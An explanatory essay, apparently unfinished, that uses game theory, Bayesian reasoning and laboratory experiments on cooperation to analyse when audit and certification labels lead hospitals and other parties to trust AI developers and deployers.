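# Audit and certification labels as grounds for trust between AI developers, deployers and those who rely on them

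## What a label has to change before anyone cooperates

Audits and certificates are outside checks on AI developers, which train models, and on deployers, which use AI systems in their own products or work. They exist because most people who depend on an AI system cannot inspect it, and any firm can claim to be careful. Suppose a hospital wants software that warns staff when a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two vendors offer it at the same price and make the same claims, but an outside body has audited only one of them and published a favourable conclusion. The hospital has to decide whether the audit is a reason to choose that vendor. Anyone who deals with AI firms faces a similar decision, so the general question is when an audit result or certificate gets a trustworthy firm cooperation that it would not otherwise get.

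The hospital's situation is common. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a survey of 2,203 hospitals that 81% used AI in 2025, and that 88% of those had models from third-party developers. Vendors' own figures can mislead hospitals. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, cites the sepsis model sold by Epic, the leading US vendor of electronic health records. The model scored an AUROC of 0.63 on outside validation, far below its advertised performance. (AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not; guessing gives 0.5.) A hospital also can't be sure that someone else will pay when a tool fails, because in the United States it is unclear who must validate medical AI and who pays for its failures, according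 to *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026).

### Types, labels, audits and certificates

A firm's *type* is a lasting disposition that determines how it acts when someone relies on it. The simplest models have two types, trustworthy and untrustworthy. The *relying party* is whoever must decide whether to cooperate with the firm, and *cooperation* is an act that benefits both sides if the firm is trustworthy and harms the relying party if it is not. For the hospital, cooperating means installing the software. A *label* is a public mark showing that a third party has checked a firm's type or conduct. A good label supplies verified information about the firm's type, which the firm could not supply by assertion alone.

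In an *audit*, an outside body examines a firm's claims or practices and reports a conclusion. *Certification* is a formal decision that a firm or system meets a stated standard, usually pass or fail and valid for a fixed time. An audit may end in a long, qualified report that only the firm's board reads, with no label. It may also end in a graded result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes four assurance levels for audits of the most capable AI systems and their developers. The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on the company's word.

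ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, also includes audits that a firm makes of itself. Such an audit produces no label, because nobody else has checked anything. A hospital that tests a vendor's tool on its own patient records learns something about the vendor, but the vendor gets nothing to show the next customer. ISO uses "accreditation" only for the recognition of certifiers, whereas URAC, an American health care accreditor, "accredits" AI vendors and users directly, which in ISO's terms is certification.

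A label often attests to less than the relying party wants to know. The sales page for URAC's *Health Care AI* accreditation offers developers "faster procurement" and the market's trust, but it also states that accreditation affirms conformance with process and governance standards and does not certify that an AI system is safe or effective. A hospital relying on the accreditation has to infer from the developer's processes and governance that the tool is good. It also has to infer from the past to the future, because verification, in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, applies to claims about events that have already occurred. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

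### The reliance threshold

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay of 1981–82, compared placing trust with placing a bet. The person who trusts knows roughly what there is to win and to lose, and needs to know the chance of winning. Let G be the relying party's gain from cooperating with a trustworthy firm, L its loss from cooperating with an untrustworthy one, and p the probability that the firm is trustworthy. Refusing to cooperate brings 0. Cooperating brings, on average,

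pG − (1 − p)L,

which is at least 0 exactly when

p ≥ L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the *reliance threshold*, the probability of trustworthiness above which the expected gain from cooperating exceeds the expected loss. Coleman wrote the same condition in odds, where the relying party trusts if p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G. Both forms assume the relying party neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake.

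Suppose the hospital gains 10 from a good sepsis tool and loses 40 from a bad one. Its threshold for buying is then a 40/50, or 0.8, probability that the vendor is trustworthy. If half of all vendors are trustworthy and the hospital knows nothing more, buying brings 5 − 20 = −15 on average, so it buys from neither vendor.

Now suppose there is an audit that 90% of trustworthy and 10% of untrustworthy vendors pass. Out of 100 vendors of each type, 90 trustworthy and 10 untrustworthy ones carry the label, so a labelled vendor is trustworthy with probability 90/100 = 0.9. That is above the threshold, and buying brings 9 − 4 = 5 on average, so the hospital buys. If the *false pass rate* (the share of untrustworthy applicants who obtain the label) is 30% instead of 10%, 90 trustworthy and 30 untrustworthy vendors carry the label. The probability is then 90/120 = 0.75, and buying brings −2.5 on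 average. The label still raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75, but the hospital doesn't buy, just as it wouldn't have without the label.

| False pass rate | Probability of trustworthiness with label | Average payoff from buying with label | Probability of trustworthiness without label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 22.5% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.75 | −2.5 | 0.125 |

The break-even row follows from Bayes' rule. A label multiplies the odds that a vendor is trustworthy by the pass rate of trustworthy vendors divided by that of untrustworthy ones. The hospital starts at even odds and needs odds of 4 to 1, so this ratio has to be at least 4. A harsh audit can achieve this even if it fails many trustworthy vendors. If 50% of trustworthy and 5% of untrustworthy vendors pass, the ratio is 10 and a labelled vendor has a 0.91 probability of being trustworthy. A label that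 can be enough for a scheduling tool may still be too weak for a sepsis alarm, because more is at stake. If the loss is 190 instead of 40, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the required ratio to 19, so an audit that passes 90% of trustworthy vendors must pass fewer than 5% of untrustworthy ones.

The label also lowers the probability that a vendor without it is trustworthy. At a false pass rate of 10%, the unlabelled group contains 10 trustworthy and 90 untrustworthy vendors, so the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.10. At 30% it falls to 0.125. Unlabelled vendors lose no sales in this example, since the hospital would have refused them anyway. They do lose sales when the relying party starts out trusting. If 85% of vendors were trustworthy, the hospital would buy from any of them before the audit existed. Once the 10% audit is in place, labelled vendors gain no sales, but an unlabelled vendor's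 probability of being trustworthy falls to about 0.39 and it loses the sale, even if the auditor failed it by mistake.

These figures assume that every vendor applies, but in practice few may. On 4 September 2026, less than a year after launching its health care AI accreditation, URAC counted eight accredited organisations. If only one in twenty vendors of each type applies, an unlabelled vendor is still trustworthy with probability 0.49, and the hospital has no reason to think worse of it. Who applies depends partly on what the label costs each type. Those costs determine whether there is a separating outcome, in which trustworthy vendors obtain the label and untrustworthy ones do not.

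James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that Coleman's condition does not explain how the relying party arrives at the probability. Bayes' rule partly answers this objection, but the relying party needs some estimate of the false pass rate to use it. That rate is hard to estimate because a certifier usually discovers that it passed an untrustworthy firm only after the firm has let someone down.

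James also points out that refusal is rarely the only alternative to trust. The relying party can monitor, insure or sue, and a hospital can test the tool on its own records before switching it on. If testing is worth v after costs, the hospital relies on the label alone only when p ≥ (L + v)/(G + L). At a probability of 0.9, the hospital still relies on the label if v = 3, which raises the threshold to 0.86, but does its own testing if v = 6, which raises it to 0.92. Labels are therefore likely to matter most to hospitals that cannot test. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 70.7% of adopting hospitals evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models, and 56.9% evaluated bias. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-resourced health systems evaluate more often than hospitals in rural or deprived areas.

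### Three games

The threshold describes one party's decision, but whether a label can produce cooperation also depends on what the other party stands to gain. Three standard games distinguish the possibilities. Each table cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's. In all three games, mutual cooperation brings each player 10, and a player who cooperates and is betrayed loses 40.

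In the *trust game*, one side relies and the other can exploit.

| | Vendor honours | Vendor exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital buys** | 10, 10 | −40, 50 |
| **Hospital declines** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A vendor that cares only about the payoffs shown will exploit a hospital that buys, so a hospital that foresees this will decline to buy. Knowing the vendor's type can change the hospital's choice, but only if some vendors honour trust. If none did, p would be 0 and no label could raise it. The hospital's type doesn't affect a self-interested vendor's choice, because the vendor earns 50 instead of 10 by exploiting any hospital that buys.

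Laboratory experiments indicate that such trustworthy types exist alongside self-interested ones. *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (Kumar, Capraro and Perc, 2020) describes the trust game that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe devised in 1995. A trustor may send money to a trustee, the amount triples on the way, and the trustee decides how much to return. In the simplest variant, the trustor sends all or nothing of one unit, and the trustee returns half or nothing. The trustor ends with 1.5 if the trustee reciprocates, 0 if the trustee keeps everything, and 1 if she never sends. She therefore stands to gain 0.5 or lose 1, so her threshold for sending is a 2/3 chance of reciprocation. A self-interested trustee returns nothing, yet experimenters have repeatedly found that many people send money and that trustees return a substantial amount.

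Kumar and colleagues also simulated populations in which players copied more successful players and had no information about a partner's type, which is roughly the situation in an anonymous market before a label is introduced. In a well-mixed population, the trusting strategies died out after about 40 rounds of copying. Trust survived only on one kind of network, in which a few players have very many contacts, and only under one of two copying rules.

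In the *assurance game*, each side wants to cooperate if it is sure the other will too. Two developers might each choose between holding back a risky model until testing is complete and releasing it at once. A hurried release earns nothing, regardless of what the rival does.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | −40, 0 |
| **A releases** | 0, −40 | 0, 0 |

Developer A's threshold is again 0.8, where p is now the probability that B holds back. If p is 0.5, A releases, although it would prefer that both wait. Knowing the partner's type can change either player's choice, and neither has to be altruistic. If B waits whatever happens, a label on B is enough for A. But if B is a *conditional cooperator*, which waits only if it expects A to wait, then B also needs assurance about A, and each has to know that the other has received assurance.

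In the one-shot *prisoner's dilemma*, defection pays whatever the other does. Kumar and colleagues describe cooperation in this game as paying a cost to give the other player a greater benefit. With a cost of 40 and a benefit of 50, the table is:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 10, 10 | −40, 50 |
| **A defects** | 50, −40 | 0, 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma differs from the assurance game in one payoff: a player who defects on a cooperator gets 50 instead of 0. This makes information about the other player's type useless to a self-interested player. Cooperating earns 50p − 40 on average and defecting earns 50p, so defecting is better by 40 at every value of p, even when p is 1. The formula L/(G + L) does not apply because it assumes that defecting always earns 0. A label could still work on players who care about more than the payoffs in the table. Someone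 who dislikes cheating a cooperator enough to give up the extra 40 is in effect playing an assurance game, even though the monetary payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

### Who relies on whom

Dealings between AI firms and those who depend on them fall into these games in different ways.

| Relying party | Firm it relies on | What cooperation consists of | Loss if the firm is untrustworthy | Game |
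|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Developer | Building the model into its work | Failures, liability | Trust |
| Customer | Deployer | Using the service | Injury, bad decisions | Trust |
| Insurer | Developer or deployer | Covering AI risks | Claims it did not price | Trust |
| Regulator | Developer or deployer | Inspecting less | Harm it should have prevented | Trust |
| Developer | Rival developer | Holding back too | Lost ground | Assurance or prisoner's dilemma |

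Deployers rely on developers and are relied on by others, and labels exist for both roles. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, runs a voluntary certification for organisations that use AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the programme does not validate or certify individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification. The certificate gives its patients outside evidence about how the network manages AI, but not about any individual tool, such as one for detecting sepsis.

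The patient's safety depends on a chain of organisations. Suppose the patient comes out ahead only if the hospital, the software vendor and the developer of the underlying model are all trustworthy, and each, given its label, has a 0.9 probability of being trustworthy, independently of the others. The probability that two of them are both trustworthy is 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.8. For all three it is 0.73, so the patient should decline. In a related argument, Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model it builds on.

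Coleman distinguished advisors, who lose only credibility when their advice is bad, from guarantors, who lose resources. Auditors are advisors in this sense. According to a note in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, reprinted in *Attestation* by the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. An insurer is a guarantor, and a policy it issues to an AI firm is some evidence about that firm. But the insurer must first be confident enough to offer cover, and Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are novel and poorly characterised. A regulator that doubts a firm can often compel it to change, an option the other relying parties lack. This alternative to cooperating may be very valuable, which raises the probability of trustworthiness the regulator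 should require before it relaxes.

The trust game no longer fits when the parties are rival developers, since both choose and both are exposed. Brundage and colleagues expect wide participation in audits to discourage companies from cutting corners for a short-term advantage, but warn that selective participation will disadvantage the responsible developers who bear the costs. Whether a label could lead rivals to hold back depends on the payoff from releasing first, shown in the lower left cell of the tables. Evidence that a rival is careful gives a developer a reason to wait if releasing first is worth less to it than shared restraint, but only confirms that it has a careful rival to exploit if releasing first is worth more.

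## Experiments in which players are told their partners' types

In 1987 the economist Robert Frank modelled a population whose members pair up to play a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators cooperate with whomever they play, and defectors exploit them. Before settling on a partner, a cooperator can learn the candidate's type only through scrutiny, which reduces the cooperator's own payoff. As an illustration, suppose each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Scrutiny reduces the payoff of the cooperator who uses it by 1.

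If a share h of the population cooperates, a cooperator who takes a partner at random earns 4h on average. A cooperator who pays 1 for scrutiny finds another cooperator and earns 4 − 1 = 3. Scrutiny therefore earns more when 4h < 3, that is, when cooperators make up less than 75% of the population.

Defectors survive because scrutiny isn't worth its cost once most people are trustworthy. When fewer than 75% of people are cooperators, cooperators scrutinise, pair up with each other and earn 3, while defectors are left with each other and earn 2. If people copy whoever earns more, cooperation spreads. Above 75%, nobody scrutinises. If h is the share of cooperators, a defector then earns 6h + 2(1 − h) = 2 + 4h, which is always 2 more than a cooperator's 4h, so defection spreads until the share of cooperators falls back to 75%. With a scrutiny cost of c, this share settles at 1 − c/4. Cutting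 the cost from 1 to 0.2 raises it to 95%, but some defectors remain at any positive cost. If the cost is above 2, cooperators who scrutinise earn less than defectors do among themselves, and cooperation dies out.

Frank's cooperators can use scrutiny to learn what a partner is like and to play with other cooperators. An audit label could similarly bring trustworthy firms together with partners like themselves (sorting), or reassure a partner who would have dealt with the firm anyway (information). Experimenters have tried to measure these effects separately.

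### How experimenters find out a subject's type

Most of the experiments use a *public goods game*, a prisoner's dilemma in which players choose how much to cooperate, often with more than two players. Each player receives, say, 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common account. In a typical group of three, each contributed token pays 0.5 to every member, so the contributor loses half a token but the group as a whole gains half a token. Each player ends with 20 tokens if no one contributes and 30 if everyone contributes everything.

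Experimenters usually find a subject's type with a method that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr introduced in 2001. They ask how much the subject would contribute at each possible level of contributions by the others, and the answers affect how much money the subject earns. In the 2001 study, about half of the subjects were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Nearly a third were selfish and gave nothing, however much the others gave.

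In 2005, Robert Kurzban and Daniel Houser classed 63% of their subjects as conditional cooperators, 20% as free riders and 13% as unconditional cooperators, and found that groups with more free riders contributed less. In *One Bad Apple* (2009), De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel object that Kurzban and Houser inferred the types from the same play the types were supposed to explain. A conditional cooperator grouped with people who give little will also give little, and so look like a free rider. Kurzban and Houser also did not control who played with whom or what players knew about each other, so their result cannot separate the effect of sorting from the effect of information.

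### Playing with cooperators and knowing it

De Oliveira and colleagues therefore measured types first, in an online task, and brought selfish subjects and conditional cooperators to the laboratory on another day. They formed groups of three in all four possible combinations of the two types and had each group play 15 rounds. They told about half of the 102 subjects how many of each type were in their group, and told the others only their own type. Before receiving these messages, everyone played one round in a different group with the same mix of types. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in that preliminary round and in the first round after the message.

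| Group | Told the make-up: before | Told: after | Not told: before | Not told: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 selfish | 6.67 | 5.89 | 5.44 | 4.44 |
| 2 selfish, 1 conditional | 3.93 | 6.67 | 5.72 | 5.94 |
| 1 selfish, 2 conditional | 10.13 | 9.06 | 7.08 | 8.25 |
| 3 conditional | 13.78 | 16.00 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

Conditional cooperators who were told that they were among their own kind gave 16.00 tokens, while those who were not told gave 9.53, a statistically significant difference. In the other three kinds of group, telling players their partners' types made no significant difference. De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperators need to know that their group contains no selfish member before they cooperate fully.

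The evidence for this is weaker than the gap suggests. Only nine subjects knew they were in all-conditional groups, and these nine had already given 4.25 tokens more than their counterparts before the message. That leaves an increase of 2.22 tokens after it, which is not statistically significant.

The same caution applies to the effect of one known selfish member. Groups that knew they had one gave an average of 9.06 tokens per member, 6.94 less than groups that knew they had none. The selfish member's low contribution cannot account for all of this difference. Even if that member gave nothing, the two conditional cooperators gave an average of only 13.6 each, compared with 16.00 in the all-conditional groups. But the two kinds of group already differed by 3.65 tokens before the message. Among groups that did not know their make-up, those with one selfish member gave only 1.28 tokens less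 per member than those with none (8.25 compared with 9.53).

Sorting alone could not have changed contributions in the first round, because subjects who were not told their partners' types had not yet seen them play. Consistent with this, among those subjects, an all-selfish and an all-conditional group together averaged 6.99 tokens per head, while two mixed groups with the same number of each type averaged 7.10. Without information, sorting can work only through experience, as conditional cooperators see their partners give and respond by continuing to give. Burlando and Guala tested this in 2005 by regrouping subjects by type a week after a first session. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2014), in *Exclude the bad actors or learn about the group*, report that the more cooperative groups kept their contributions high and that sorting raised contributions overall. It is unclear how much those subjects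 knew about the grouping.

Over all 15 rounds, de Oliveira and colleagues estimate that each additional conditional cooperator raised a group's contributions by 5.8 percentage points of the possible maximum, and that telling players their group's make-up raised them by 4.2. The first figure, however, includes the additional member's own generosity, and the second comes from a regression that holds players' expectations constant, although information probably works mainly by changing those expectations. The effect of information was largest in the first five rounds, at 12 points, and was not significant in the next five.

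Contributions also declined in groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators, even when players knew that everyone in their group was one. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute this to subjects reacting more strongly to disappointments than to pleasant surprises, but their estimates of the two effects are close. A shortfall of one token from what a player expected lowered the player's next contribution by 0.067, and an excess of one token raised it by 0.054.

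### Knowing exactly how partners respond

A player told only that a partner is a conditional cooperator doesn't know how much the partner gives, or in response to what. In *When best-replies are not in equilibrium*, Wolff (2015) gave some subjects this information. The 236 participants, all with experience of such games, first stated what they would contribute for every combination of contributions by two partners. They then played a single round in new groups of three, with an endowment of 20 euros. Some saw both partners' complete contribution schedules before choosing, and knew that the partners saw theirs.

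In *What are the equilibria in linear public-good experiments?*, Wolff used the schedules to calculate the *equilibria* of every group of three that these participants could have formed. An equilibrium is a set of contributions at which no member wants to change his or her own, given what the others contribute. Three people who always match the average of the others can settle at 0, at 20 or at any common level between, but one selfish member may leave 0 as the only equilibrium. In 60% of the groups, the only equilibrium was for nobody to contribute, and 38% had several equilibria. With random grouping, complete information about types could therefore support cooperation in only a minority of groups. Since 60% of the participants were conditional cooperators, a random group of three would contain only conditional cooperators about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

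Participants contributed an average of 30% of their endowment without the schedules, 31% with them, and 22% when they could also look up the equilibria. Chance differences between the groups distort these averages, which seem to show that information had no effect or lowered contributions. Zero was the only equilibrium for 75% of the groups without schedules, 44% of those that saw them, and 69% of those that could also look up the equilibria.

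The result is different when similar groups are compared. In groups whose only equilibrium was zero contributions, Wolff's figures imply average contributions of about 26% without schedules and 13 to 14% with them. In the remaining groups, the implied average is a little over 40% in all three conditions, although only 12 people played in such groups without schedules. Information about types thus roughly halved contributions where cooperation could not last and did not noticeably raise them where it could.

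This is almost the reverse of what de Oliveira and colleagues found, possibly because a schedule alone does not determine what its owner will do. A conditional cooperator gives what he or she expects others to give, so the others also have to guess those expectations. Participants could list up to four guesses about their partners' contributions, with a cash prize for a correct one. Among those who had seen the schedules, 80 to 89% failed to list the right combination in groups with several equilibria, and just over half failed in groups where zero was the only equilibrium. In these latter groups, up to a third of participants expected substantial contributions from selfish partners, who almost never made any. About 80% of participants acted consistently with at least one of their guesses, so the problem was mostly that the guesses were wrong. In an assurance game, verified types may therefore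 not be enough unless the players also have a reason to expect the cooperative outcome.

### Voluntary and compulsory disclosure

The experimenter decided who learned what in these experiments, but Kamei (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Information and Cooperation in Simultaneous-Move Economic Interactions*, left that choice to the subjects. In his experiment, 292 students at Durham University played 20 rounds in changing pairs. Each player again had 20 tokens, but every contributed token paid 0.8 to each player in the pair. From the second round on, players in the main conditions could show their new partner what they had contributed in the previous round. Disclosure was free or cost one token, worth 2.5 pence. Players were either paired at random or sorted so that those who disclosed met others who disclosed.

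| Condition | Share of decisions to disclose | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure impossible, random partners | – | 3.91 |
| Costs 1 token, random partners | 23.0% | 5.90 |
| Free, random partners | 53.9% | 7.48 |
| Free, sorted partners | 70.7% | 7.82 |
| Costs 1 token, sorted partners | 52.8% | 9.21 |
| Compulsory, random partners | – | 11.53 |

Another condition helps to separate the effect of sorting from that of information. Players could pay one token to meet others who had also paid, but nobody saw anyone's past contributions. Kamei reports an average contribution of 6.31 tokens, 2.4 more than when players could neither disclose nor sort. Adding disclosure to paid sorting raised contributions by about another 3 tokens, so each effect accounts for roughly half of the total gain. The two effects are not fully separated, because players who paid knew that their partner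 had paid too and might have taken that as a sign of good intentions.

Players disclosed mostly when they had contributed a lot. When disclosure was free and partners were random, players who had just contributed 17 to 20 tokens disclosed 94.5% of the time, compared with 12.8% for those who had contributed nothing. Charging one token for disclosure lowered these rates to 69.5% and 2.8%.

Kamei found from players' stated expectations that, with random partners, they expected the same from someone who disclosed nothing as from someone who disclosed a contribution of zero. This resembles the hospital's inference about unlabelled vendors. If silence counts as zero and disclosure is free, anyone who gave more than zero has a reason to disclose. Yet players who had contributed 5 to 8 tokens disclosed only 56.7% of the time. Kamei suggests that some of them did not expect partners to be suspicious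 of silence, or did not think it through that far.

Players who stayed silent also lost fairly little. When disclosure was free and partners were random, players who disclosed gave 11.8 tokens to partners who also disclosed and 9.6 to silent ones. They had a reason to be generous to silent partners, because their next partner could see what they had given. As a result, players who disclosed earned less than silent players when partners were random, but more when partners were sorted. An earlier experiment, Kamei (2017), let players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma hide their identity. Some hid and defected, and a few never learned to stop hiding, although players who showed their identity kept defecting against them. When hiding was expensive, almost everyone showed their identity and cooperated.

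Compulsory disclosure produced the highest contributions, nearly three times those without disclosure. This result comes from two sessions with 24 subjects in all, each of whom met the same five people throughout, whereas most subjects in the other conditions drew partners from sessions of twelve. With so few possible partners, players may contribute more because they are likely to meet the same partner again. The difference between compulsory disclosure and costly sorted disclosure is not statistically significant. Players who chose to disclose in the sorted condition gave almost as much as players under compulsory disclosure, and the sorted condition's average was lower because those who did not disclose gave little.

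Kamei's players disclosed an action, and a selfish player can imitate a cooperative action. He had measured types beforehand with the 2001 method. Before the last round, free riders contributed about as much as conditional cooperators. In the last round, when no future partner would see their choice, the free riders gave very little. The decision to disclose hardly distinguished the types either. With free disclosure and random partners, conditional cooperators disclosed 55.3% of the time and free riders 50.3%. By Bayes' rule, learning that a partner has disclosed multiplies the odds that the partner is a conditional cooperator rather than a free rider by only 1.1. In the costly sorted condition, free riders disclosed 66.4% of the time and conditional cooperators 46.7%, although there were only about eight free riders. A record of past behaviour can thus sustain cooperation for as long as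 people expect others to look at it, without revealing who would cooperate if nobody looked. Feedback from past trades has the same limitation.

### What the experimenters kept constant

In Frank's model, cooperators pay to find out a partner's type, but in the laboratory the experimenter establishes it at no charge to the subjects. Kamei charged one token, but only for showing a record that already existed.

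Mistakes were also few. The messages and schedules accurately reported a subject's past choices, and no selfish subject could obtain a cooperator's label by deceiving or paying the examiner. The remaining error came from using past choices to predict new ones. De Oliveira and colleagues recruited selfish subjects who had given nothing, or almost nothing, in the typing task, yet all-selfish groups gave 4 to 6 tokens per person in the first round. None of these experimenters varied the false pass rate, which determined whether a label was worth anything in the hospital's case.

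Subjects did not apply for labels either. De Oliveira and colleagues and Wolff classified everyone, so no one could draw conclusions from a missing label. They also gave subjects little reason to try to look cooperative while being classified. Wolff told participants that others might later see some of their earlier behaviour, since hiding this would have been deceptive. But he ran the classification task as one of six experiments, explained each only when it began and paid for only one, chosen by a die roll. A participant who wanted to look cooperative could not tell which choices would count.

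A firm that applies for a certificate knows what the assessment is for, and Hugh-Jones and Reinstein studied how this kind of knowledge affects the evidence. Their subjects played two public goods games in a row and could exclude a group member in between. In one condition they saw who had contributed what in the first game and could single out a low contributor. In the other they saw the contributions without names and could exclude only someone at random. When subjects could be singled out, they gave more in the first game, but their contributions predicted their behaviour in the second game less well. The other subjects understood this and relied less on first-game contributions when predicting second-game behaviour. Once the threat of exclusion had passed, subjects who could have been singled out contributed significantly less in the second game than those in the anonymous condition.

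## When paying for a certificate tells good developers from bad

A developer usually has to apply and pay for a certificate, so its decision to do so can be evidence of whether it is trustworthy. If only trustworthy developers find the fee worth paying, relying parties can trust a certificate even when the certifier often makes mistakes.

### Lemons and signals

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Its main example is used cars, but the argument also applies to AI tools. Suppose a trustworthy developer's tool is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to make, while an untrustworthy developer's tool is worth 20 and costs nothing to make. If half of all developers are trustworthy, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 60. Trustworthy developers would lose 10 on every sale at that price,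 so they leave the market. Buyers foresee this and offer only 20. Only bad tools are sold, each creating a net gain of 20, although each good tool would have created a net gain of 30.

Trustworthy developers could stay in the market if they could do something that untrustworthy ones would not find worth copying. Michael Spence worked out the condition for this in 1973, using education as his example. Able workers produce 2 and other workers produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make workers more productive, and each unit costs able workers 0.5 and other workers 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. Able workers gain from meeting it if y is below 2, while other workers lose if y is above 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups, and it can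 do so only because education costs able workers less.

### Which fees separate the types

A certification fee is the same for both types, but trustworthy developers get more for it because they pass more often. Let V be what a developer gains from being believed, h the probability that a trustworthy developer passes, and f the probability that an untrustworthy one does. Each applicant pays a fee F whether it passes or not. A trustworthy developer applies if hV is at least F, and an untrustworthy one stays away if fV is less than F. The fee separates them when

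fV < F ≤ hV.

With V = 100, h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, any fee above 10 and up to 90 separates trustworthy developers from untrustworthy ones. If f is 0.8, the fee has to be above 80 and at most 90. Spence's condition holds here if we measure the cost per certificate obtained. At a fee of 45, a developer that reapplies until it passes pays an average of 50 if it is trustworthy and 450 if it is not. Allowing repeat applications therefore doesn't undermine the separation, as long as each one costs the full fee and gets a fresh assessment.

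In the earlier hospital example, where every vendor applied, a false pass rate of 30% made the label too weak to act on. If a sale is worth 100 to either type of vendor, a fee between 30 and 90 would make the same audit fully convincing, because no untrustworthy vendor would apply. A lower fee, such as 20, deters only some of them. If all untrustworthy vendors applied, the hospital would ignore the label and nobody would pay for it. In one equilibrium, 75 of every 100 untrustworthy vendors apply, so a labelled vendor is trustworthy with a probability of 0.8. At that probability the hospital is indifferent between buying and not buying. It buys from labelled vendors two-thirds of the time, which makes an untrustworthy vendor's expected gain from applying equal to the fee.

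The derivation assumes that good and bad developers gain equally from being believed. In the trust game described earlier, however, a vendor earned 10 by honouring the hospital's trust and 50 by exploiting it. With those gains, the fee has to be above 50f and at most 10h. If h is 0.9, no fee works unless the false pass rate, f, is below 18%. In general, h/f has to exceed the ratio of the bad developer's gain to the good developer's, which is 5 here.

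A flat fee also works badly when developers differ in size. With a fee of 50 and the original pass rates, a trustworthy start-up that would gain 40 from being believed does not apply, because its expected gain from applying is only 36. An untrustworthy large developer that would gain 600 does apply, because its expected gain is 60.

### Whether the seller or the buyer pays

A certifier without competitors would charge as much as trustworthy developers are willing to pay, which is 90 in the first example. The certificate would still distinguish them from untrustworthy developers, but they would gain nothing from buying it. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) examines how the outcome changes if the certifier sells to buyers instead. The model has one seller, one buyer and one certifier that never makes a mistake. The certifier announces its price, and the seller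 learns the quality of its product and sets a price for it. Then the seller or the buyer, whichever the certifier sells to, decides whether to pay for certification. Finally, the buyer decides whether to buy the product.

If the seller decides whether to seek certification, the result is a *signalling game*. With the values from the lemons example, a trustworthy developer can sell a certified tool for 100. After production costs of 70, it is willing to pay the certifier up to 30. An untrustworthy developer never applies, since it would fail. Buyers can therefore tell whether a tool is good by whether it has a certificate, and all the good tools are sold. The certifier earns 30 from half of the developers, or 15 per developer on average.

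If the buyer decides whether to check, certification is an *inspection game*. Suppose trustworthy developers ask 80 for their tools. An untrustworthy developer can sell for 20 without pretending, or ask 80 and hope the buyer doesn't check. If buyers always checked, nobody would pretend and checking would waste money, but if they never checked, every untrustworthy developer would pretend. In equilibrium, buyers check 75% of the time, because a one-in-four chance of 80 is worth the same as a certain 20. How many developers pretend depends on what a check costs.

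| Price of a check | Untrustworthy developers that ask 80 | Probability that a developer asking 80 is trustworthy | Certifier's income per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 33% | 0.75 | 7.5 |

At a price of 80, the buyer gains 20 from a good tool and loses 60 on a bad one, so the buyer's reliance threshold is a 0.75 chance that the tool is good. A check is worth most to a buyer at that threshold, since a buyer who is nearly sure either way has little reason to pay for one. A certifier that sells to buyers therefore earns most when they are most in doubt. Stahl and Strausz prove that such a certifier, if it maximises profit, sets the price that makes the market least transparent, whereas one that sells to sellers has no such incentive. They also show that the certifier earns more from sellers, as in this example, and note that commercial certifiers tend to charge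 the seller.

The result assumes that the certifier is honest, although an auditor paid by the developers it examines may have reason to pass bad ones. Stahl and Strausz leave such problems aside, arguing that a bad seller would like to bribe the certifier whether buyers or sellers pay for certification. Sellers can also deceive an honest certifier. Stiftung Warentest, a state-subsidised German organisation that tests consumer products, used to order samples from producers but now buys them in shops, after finding that producers had manipulated the samples. If someone subsidises certification so that its price is below the cost of providing it, letting buyers pay may be better for society.

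### How little a certifier may reveal

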